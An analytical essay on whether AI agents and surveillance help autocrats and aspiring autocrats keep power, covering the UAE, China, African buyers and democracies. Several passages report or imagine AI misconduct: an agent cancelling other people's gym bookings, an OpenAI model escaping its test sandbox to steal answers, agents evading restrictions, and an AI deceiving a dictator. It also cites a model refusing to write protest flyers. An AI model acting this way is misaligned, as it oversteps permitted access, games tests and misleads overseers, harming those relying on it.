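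Since then, the government has mostly been preparing. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop to launch the strategy and policy part of the project, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The workshop's slogan, "Human leads, AI enables", was much more cautious than the April announcement. Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the cabinet approved a full strategy only in late November. One of its targets is to halve the time that government operations take. Most of the two years remain, and the government has yet to show that agents can do half of its work.

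The plan also replaces fewer people than you would expect from the headline figure. The government intends to train 80,000 federal employees to use AI, and the Dubai Media Office later announced that the first phase covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Using an agent to renew trading licences saves money and may remove a chance to take a bribe, but the clerks who did that work were never likely to try to overthrow the president.

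Even a figure of 50% in 2028 would need careful reading, because a minister who expects to be graded on adopting AI agents has a reason to count an old online form as an agent.

### The engineers behind the system

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that if the Emirates, or some harsher government, automated its police analysts and censors, the ruler would depend instead on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the software. They call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who protected the emperors and eventually auctioned off the empire.

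A ruler can more or less tell whether a general has won a battle, but he cannot tell whether an engineer has set an AI system's threshold honestly. The engineers choose which threats the system flags and which reports reach the ruler, and they can change the rules for deciding whom the police arrest without him or his aides noticing.

Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a crisis like the one in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched towards Moscow. Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening, but a future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted calls and camera images. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could help them simply by delaying the alerts a few hours.

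Russia already treats programmers as indispensable. When they began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine, the Kremlin let them defer conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. It later excused IT workers from the mobilisation of September 2022. Gunitsky points out that a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to please all of them. But Russia also needs programmers for its war and its banks, so these benefits are only weak evidence that the Kremlin fears for its surveillance systems.

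The engineers command no troops, so they can deprive a ruler of information but need somebody else to remove him. He can also divide their work between rival teams, as Biya divides his army. If each of three teams had a 10% chance of joining a plot, and they decided independently, the chance of all three joining would be one in a thousand. But the ruler would still have to work out which team was lying when their reports disagreed, and three teams would know his secrets instead of one.

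So a ruler who automates would still have to buy loyalty, and from people whose work he understands less well. Automation may still be a reasonable choice despite this objection, because he might reasonably prefer to worry about 60 engineers rather than 6,000 intelligence officers.

### Suppliers who can switch the system off

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and have to rent it from abroad. OpenAI is a partner in the Emirates' giant data centre in Abu Dhabi and will operate it with Oracle. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the partners in the government's new platform for AI agents. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the leading models.

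Customers of such companies can lose access because of a government order, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released a model called Fable on 9 June. Three days later, according to Schneier, the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from it. Gunitsky says the order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

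The order was not aimed at autocrats, and it lasted less than three weeks. A licensing office could cope with losing access to a model by going back to paper or switching to another one, but a security service that lost its analysts' main tool during an uprising would be in much more trouble. The US government might choose that moment to withdraw it.

Rulers have depended on foreigners in this way before. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, who were foreigners, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Foreign guards have few local allies, so they are badly placed to take power themselves. Microsoft is badly placed to do so for the same reason, and the danger with both is that they leave.

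The Emirates plans to keep at least 90% of its AI agents and models inside secure government infrastructure. That would protect its data better and might keep the agents running for a while without foreign help, but the government would still need foreign companies for new models and repairs. A ruler could instead download a Chinese open-weight model. Nobody can switch off his copy, but he would need his own engineers to run it, so he would again face the problem of trusting them.

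### Who makes the arrests?

Lian uses the term "last-mile problem" to mean that software can put a person's name on a list but cannot forcibly remove that person from a house.

Fortune (2025) describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who want Beijing to stop local officials from seizing their land. The government receives details of their train tickets, purchases, messages and calls, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to reach Beijing about 20 times in the past few years. Each time the authorities have sent masked men to grab them, often before they could set off.

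The Yangs' story shows that surveillance still needs men to act on it, and that finding them is easy when the target is one family. If four men can stop the Yangs, stopping 100,000 families like them on the same day would take 400,000 men, and some of those men might have relatives among the farmers.

AI can partly close this gap by monitoring the enforcers too, though this is much less useful against a mutiny than against individual shirking. If three soldiers in a company of 100 refuse to fire, their body cameras and phones could identify them, and the other 97 can arrest them. If 60 refuse, the cameras will still identify them, but the remaining 40 will probably not try to arrest them.

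Lian's point matters most in the rare crises that decide whether a ruler survives, because in ordinary years a government with well-paid police can usually find someone willing to make an arrest.

### The ruler as a puppet

The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries about the AI system itself. In *Nexus* (2024), he imagines surveillance software waking a dictator at four in the morning to warn him that his defence minister is about to assassinate him, and to ask for permission to kill the minister first. The dictator will die if he refuses and the warning is true, but if he agrees, he lets a machine decide who may serve him, perhaps because of a lie.

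Harari thinks dictatorships are especially vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. To gain control of one, an AI system would have to win the trust of a single suspicious man, whereas in a democracy it would have to deceive courts, legislators and journalists. Harari compares such a ruler to the emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, to control what he heard from Rome.

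Software that screens ministers for disloyalty could cause trouble through errors alone, even if it had no ambitions of its own. Suppose one minister in 100 is plotting, and the software classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of loyal ministers correctly. Half of the ministers it flags will be loyal. A ruler who executed everyone it flagged would kill as many loyal ministers as plotters, and he would never learn which were which.

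AI agents also sometimes carry out instructions in ways nobody wanted. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier describe an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model taking a hacking test left its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. If a ruler told such a system to prevent coups, it might cut the phone lines to all his generals.

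Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI could use military force to overthrow a government. Even if he is right, Harari's scenario is still possible, because the AI only has to influence the decisions of a ruler who already controls the weapons. But nobody has yet reported a ruler in this position, and a dictator who distrusts even his own brother may readily distrust an AI too.

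### What full replacement would take

More capable AI might overcome several of these objections. The ruler would no longer need the engineers if AI could maintain itself, or the police if robots could enforce his orders. Gunitsky thinks AI systems will need people to run them for the foreseeable future, but a prominent AI researcher he spoke to in the summer of 2026 was convinced that they would soon be fully autonomous.

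| What the ruler would need | How far it exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI that repairs and retrains itself | Agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still direct the work and run the data centres |
| AI that reliably does what he intends | Developers cannot guarantee this, and agents sometimes get round restrictions to finish a task |
| Machines that can guard, arrest and shoot | Drones can kill, usually with people operating them, but no government has robots that could replace its police or army |
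| Chips and spare parts that nobody can withhold | Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, and China's own are less powerful |

Self-maintenance is the closest of these to being achieved, and AI is improving at software work quickly enough that Gunitsky's objection could become much weaker within a few years. But AI that maintains itself would make Harari's warning more serious, because the engineers who might betray a ruler are also the people most likely to notice that the system is misleading him.

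Robots are further behind. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article from Georgetown University, argues that AI could automate violence as well as surveillance. Killing is easier to automate than most police work. A drone can attack a crowd, but a robot arresting a man in a block of flats would have to climb the stairs, get through the door, identify him among the people inside and bring him out alive.

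A ruler could benefit long before robots can do all of this. If 50 drone operators could do the work of 1,000 riflemen, he would need only 50 people willing to fire on a crowd, and he could choose them from his most fanatical supporters. The coup report from Forethought makes a similar point about a few battalions of loyal machines. The enforcement gap would then shrink gradually.

The transition would be dangerous for the ruler, though, because guards who expect robots to soon replace them have a reason to act against him while they still have the guns. A sensible ruler would keep paying the guards and tell them the robots are there to assist them, which they might believe.

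### Could AI refuse?

Some developers train their models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its army or its economy. The hope is that AI's refusals could replace those of the soldiers and officials whose jobs it takes.

This could be a real obstacle to a general or an elected president trying to plan a coup with a commercial model. It would do less to restrain an entrenched leader, who already has power and usually keeps it through procedures that look legal. A model asked to draft an amendment abolishing a term limit would have to judge whether the courts, the press and the opposition could still resist it. The criteria in Anthropic's constitution include whether power was gained fairly and remains accountable, but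 reasonable people disagree about how to apply them in particular cases.

Much of the daily work of repression also looks harmless when it is split into small tasks. One agent could list the civil servants who missed a rally, another could find their home addresses, and a third could schedule the visits. A model given only the second request would have little reason to refuse it. If developers made their models cautious enough to refuse it, the models would also refuse many legitimate requests from people such as payroll clerks.

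Refusals can hurt the ruler's opponents as well, as when Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write protest flyers about Xi Jinping.

A ruler whose AI system refused an order could look for another supplier or pay engineers to train the refusals out of an open-weight model. The replacement may not work quite as well, but getting it is far easier than replacing an army that has refused to shoot.

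## Which governments gain most from AI?

China's Communist Party spent decades building a network of people who watch the public before it added cameras and software. A government without such a network can now buy cameras, face recognition and a control room as one package.

Carrozza and colleagues expect aspiring autocrats to gain more from AI than established ones. An elected leader who wanted control like China's used to need years of recruiting and organising, and AI offers a faster way. They name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia as interested buyers, alongside Myanmar's military rulers.

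A leader in more danger of losing power has more to gain from AI. Suppose an established autocrat has a 4% chance of losing power each year, or about 18% over five years, while a hybrid regime's leader has a 40% chance of losing an election held every five years. If AI cut the autocrat's yearly risk by a quarter, his five-year risk would fall by about 4 percentage points, while the same cut would lower the elected leader's risk by 10 points. But the elected leader probably has fewer trained police and worse records, which could make AI less useful to him. If it cut his risk by only a ninth, he would gain about 4 points, the same as the autocrat.

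### Who buys surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements and news reports for international sales of face recognition and similar systems. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by Chinese firms and 215 by American ones. The table shows the average number of deals per buying country among the 100 largest economies.

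| Seller | 48 strong democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies made about twice as many deals as weak democracies and autocracies, probably because they are richer. Once Beraja and colleagues accounted for wealth and compared these deals with trade in other advanced technology, the weak democracies and autocracies were slightly more inclined to buy. Chinese firms sold disproportionately to them, while American firms did not, but China accounted for only about a quarter of their deals.

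African governments also buy surveillance technology from many countries. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) lists Chinese, American, British, European and Israeli firms among the suppliers to Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. If one country refused to supply a ruler, that ruler could probably buy from another.

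Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher, although the margin of error runs from roughly zero to almost 20. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and strong democracies showed no such pattern. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a pattern similar to that of surveillance AI. These governments therefore seem to have wanted surveillance AI at least partly to control protest, as police in China did.

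### Political freedom after the purchase

Beraja and colleagues also tracked the quality of elections, using measures such as government harassment of the opposition and media bias. Between the mid-2000s and about 2020, elections deteriorated more in the weak democracies and autocracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest.

They do not think the purchases caused the decline. A leader tightening his control may buy cameras and harass his opponents as parts of the same plan. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. This suggests that the buyer's intentions probably matter more than anything special about Chinese equipment.

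Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during high unrest were also less likely to become democratic. Of the 21 with above-median imports, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. If the imports had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in nine.

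Beraja and colleagues put weak democracies and autocracies in the same group, so their results don't show whether aspiring autocrats gain more than established ones. The results could come mainly from weak democracies, or mainly from autocracies like Saudi Arabia, where nobody can vote the ruler out.

### Eleven African buyers

According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, the Institute of Development Studies' March 2026 report on AI surveillance spending covers the governments of Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

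These countries have installed at least 35,000 smart cameras, according to iAfrica. That is roughly one for every 17,000 of their around 600 million people, far sparser coverage than in Chinese cities. Spending is also very uneven. Mauritius spent $456 million, almost as much as Nigeria, which has nearly 200 times as many people.

Chinese companies supplied all 11 governments. The South China Morning Post reports that the researchers found that governments often used the systems against opposition politicians, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists.

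Several governments that bought Chinese smart-city systems still lost power. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on their opponents, which Huawei denied. Museveni still rules Uganda, but Zambia's president, Edgar Lungu, lost the 2021 election by about 20 points. In 2024 voters in Mauritius voted out their government, and in Senegal the president's chosen successor lost to a man who had left prison ten days earlier. CSIS's *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* also lists Botswana and Ghana as users of these systems, and both countries' ruling parties lost elections in 2024.

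These defeats show that surveillance cannot keep a sufficiently unpopular leader in power if they have to win a real election. They are weaker evidence about close elections. Watching the opposition's organisers might gain a leader two or three points, which would not have saved Lungu but could decide a nearly even race.

### Cameras without staff or records

A government can buy a surveillance system and then be unable to use it. In 2010 Nigeria ordered a camera network for Abuja and Lagos from the Chinese company ZTE for about $470 million, most of it covered by a Chinese loan. Many of the cameras stopped working. Years later, members of parliament were still asking what had gone wrong while the government repaid the loan. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much surveillance a country has.

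Even working cameras are of little use without good records. Suppose a government has usable photographs of 40% of adults, and half the addresses in its files are out of date. In a crowd of 1,000, the police could name at most 400 people and find 200 of them at home.

Richer countries also have unreliable government data. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, cite reports that national law enforcement databases in the United States are routinely out of date or wrong.

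Poor records matter less to a ruler who wants to track only a few hundred people. His police already know the faces of the main opposition politicians, and they can put cameras where those people meet, as several African governments seem to have done. Foreign technicians can also make up for a lack of trained staff, at least for a while.

Bencherif adds two reasons why even a weak state might benefit. African governments have collected telephone, tax and bank records for decades, and AI makes those files much easier to search. Fear of being watched may also keep people at home. He cites research by CIPESA, an African digital policy group, that found people speaking out and gathering in public less in 14 countries where surveillance had expanded without proper safeguards. Governments that buy surveillance often arrest critics as well, so it is hard to know how much of that fear comes from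 the technology.

In poorer countries, a lack of staff and records probably limits mass surveillance far more than it limits the pursuit of known opponents, which may be all that a leader facing an election needs.

### Surveillance systems in democracies

Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar, began using Chinese face recognition cameras in December 2020, under an elected government. Seven weeks later the army seized power and took control of the cameras. Carrozza and colleagues warn that such systems can outlast the governments that buy them, because a network is hard to remove once officials have connected it to national identity records. Democracies therefore have to consider how a future leader could use the systems they install today.

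Sania and colleagues studied six AI systems, four of them run by democracies. They followed each one through ten stages, including the original idea, purchase, testing, launch and oversight, and looked for features that make authoritarian practices easier. They had expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies.

| System | Where | Purpose | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
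| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates | Police must record why they search the data, but often give vague reasons |
| Face recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public | Operators have wide discretion and follow inconsistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Gaza (run by Israel's army) | Identifies suspected militants as targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
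| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Lists people for police to investigate | Connected cameras have software to detect Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow metro | Recognises passengers' faces | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

In varying combinations, both democracies and autocracies connected previously separate databases, left gaps in the rules or exempted the police from them, and relied on human checks that people skipped. Moscow's authorities had presented Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares. The software did not have to be sophisticated. In Xinjiang, advanced cameras fed a system that used simple rules to decide whom to detain.

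No official can switch off Flock Safety's whole camera network, and nobody is clearly responsible when someone misuses it. This danger is less common in autocracies. The cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and businesses and homeowners' associations own much of the data. Informal sharing of that data lets federal agencies get round state laws that restrict its use. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) connects the study it reports on to recent scrutiny of tools that help US immigration officers choose deportation targets.

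Sania and colleagues conclude that a country's type of government does not fully explain the risk. But they chose their cases from surveillance and policing systems with plenty of public documentation, and they left the study of features that might prevent abuse to later research. Looking only for dangerous features in such systems is likely to turn them up under any type of government.

These cases suggest that democracy still helps to check how governments use AI. Amsterdam is the only government confirmed to have shut its system down, which it did after audits found bias. Outside evaluators tested only SlimmeCheck and the British vans. But democratic scrutiny is not reliable, since police in Britain and the United States are still expanding their systems.

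An elected leader of a rich democracy who wanted to entrench himself would therefore need to import very little, because the cameras and databases would already be in place. His main task would be to remove the judges, auditors and officials who limit their use. *KI als Risiko für die Demokratie* (Voelsen and Schade 2026), a paper for the German research institute SWP, also treats AI as a risk to democracy because AI could promote digital authoritarianism.

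### Could anger at AI elect an autocrat?

AI could also harm democracy by making voters angry. Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes this argument in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026). He welcomes Americans' new interest in AI safety and wants federal legislation, but thinks much of the debate has become anger at data centres and company bosses.

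According to Botvinick, the idea that a few corrupt oligarchs have captured the government dominated the 2026 midterm campaign. In September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon spoke back to back at an event in Washington. Botvinick fears that anger at the oligarchs could bring to power leaders who would use AI to dominate everyone else.

A leader could promise to take AI away from the oligarchs and then keep it for himself. Voters who wanted AI companies punished might let the government take emergency powers over those companies, and those powers could give it control of the best models.

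There is some evidence that automation changes how people vote. In 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, people whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support radical-right parties, according to a 2021 study by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, cited in a polemical blog post, *They Think Ai Requires Fascism to Work* (Bean, 2026). But AI threatens workers such as lawyers and programmers, who may react differently from factory workers, and a vote for a radical party does not necessarily produce an autocrat.

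Public anger could just as easily lead to laws that make AI harder to abuse. Botvinick also works for one of the companies people are angry with, which gives him a reason to see that anger as dangerous. His scenario is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that voters' anger at AI has brought an aspiring autocrat to power.

### How much AI changes the odds

AI probably changes a leader's chances of keeping power most in hybrid regimes. Leaders there can still lose, they have fewer people to watch the public than China does, and they may need to weaken only a few opponents to win a close election. This judgement is only moderately firm because it is based more on reasoning than on measured results. No study has separated hybrid regimes from other buyers of AI, and leaders with modern tools have lost in Hungary, Zambia and elsewhere.

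Established autocracies probably come second. There is better evidence that AI works for them, at least against small protests in China, but many of their rulers were already fairly safe. The evidence is fairly strong that a rich autocracy with a large police force can use AI to suppress local unrest, but much weaker that this keeps the ruler in office longer. Cameroon would gain less from the same equipment than China does, though it might gain a lot in a succession crisis.

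Democracies come last for now, because courts, journalists and rival parties can still expose abuses and sometimes stop them. This is the least certain of the three judgements. It could change after a single election, and it assumes that a leader still needs officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. If AI could replace those people, several democracies would be among the most exposed countries, because they have the most advanced AI.
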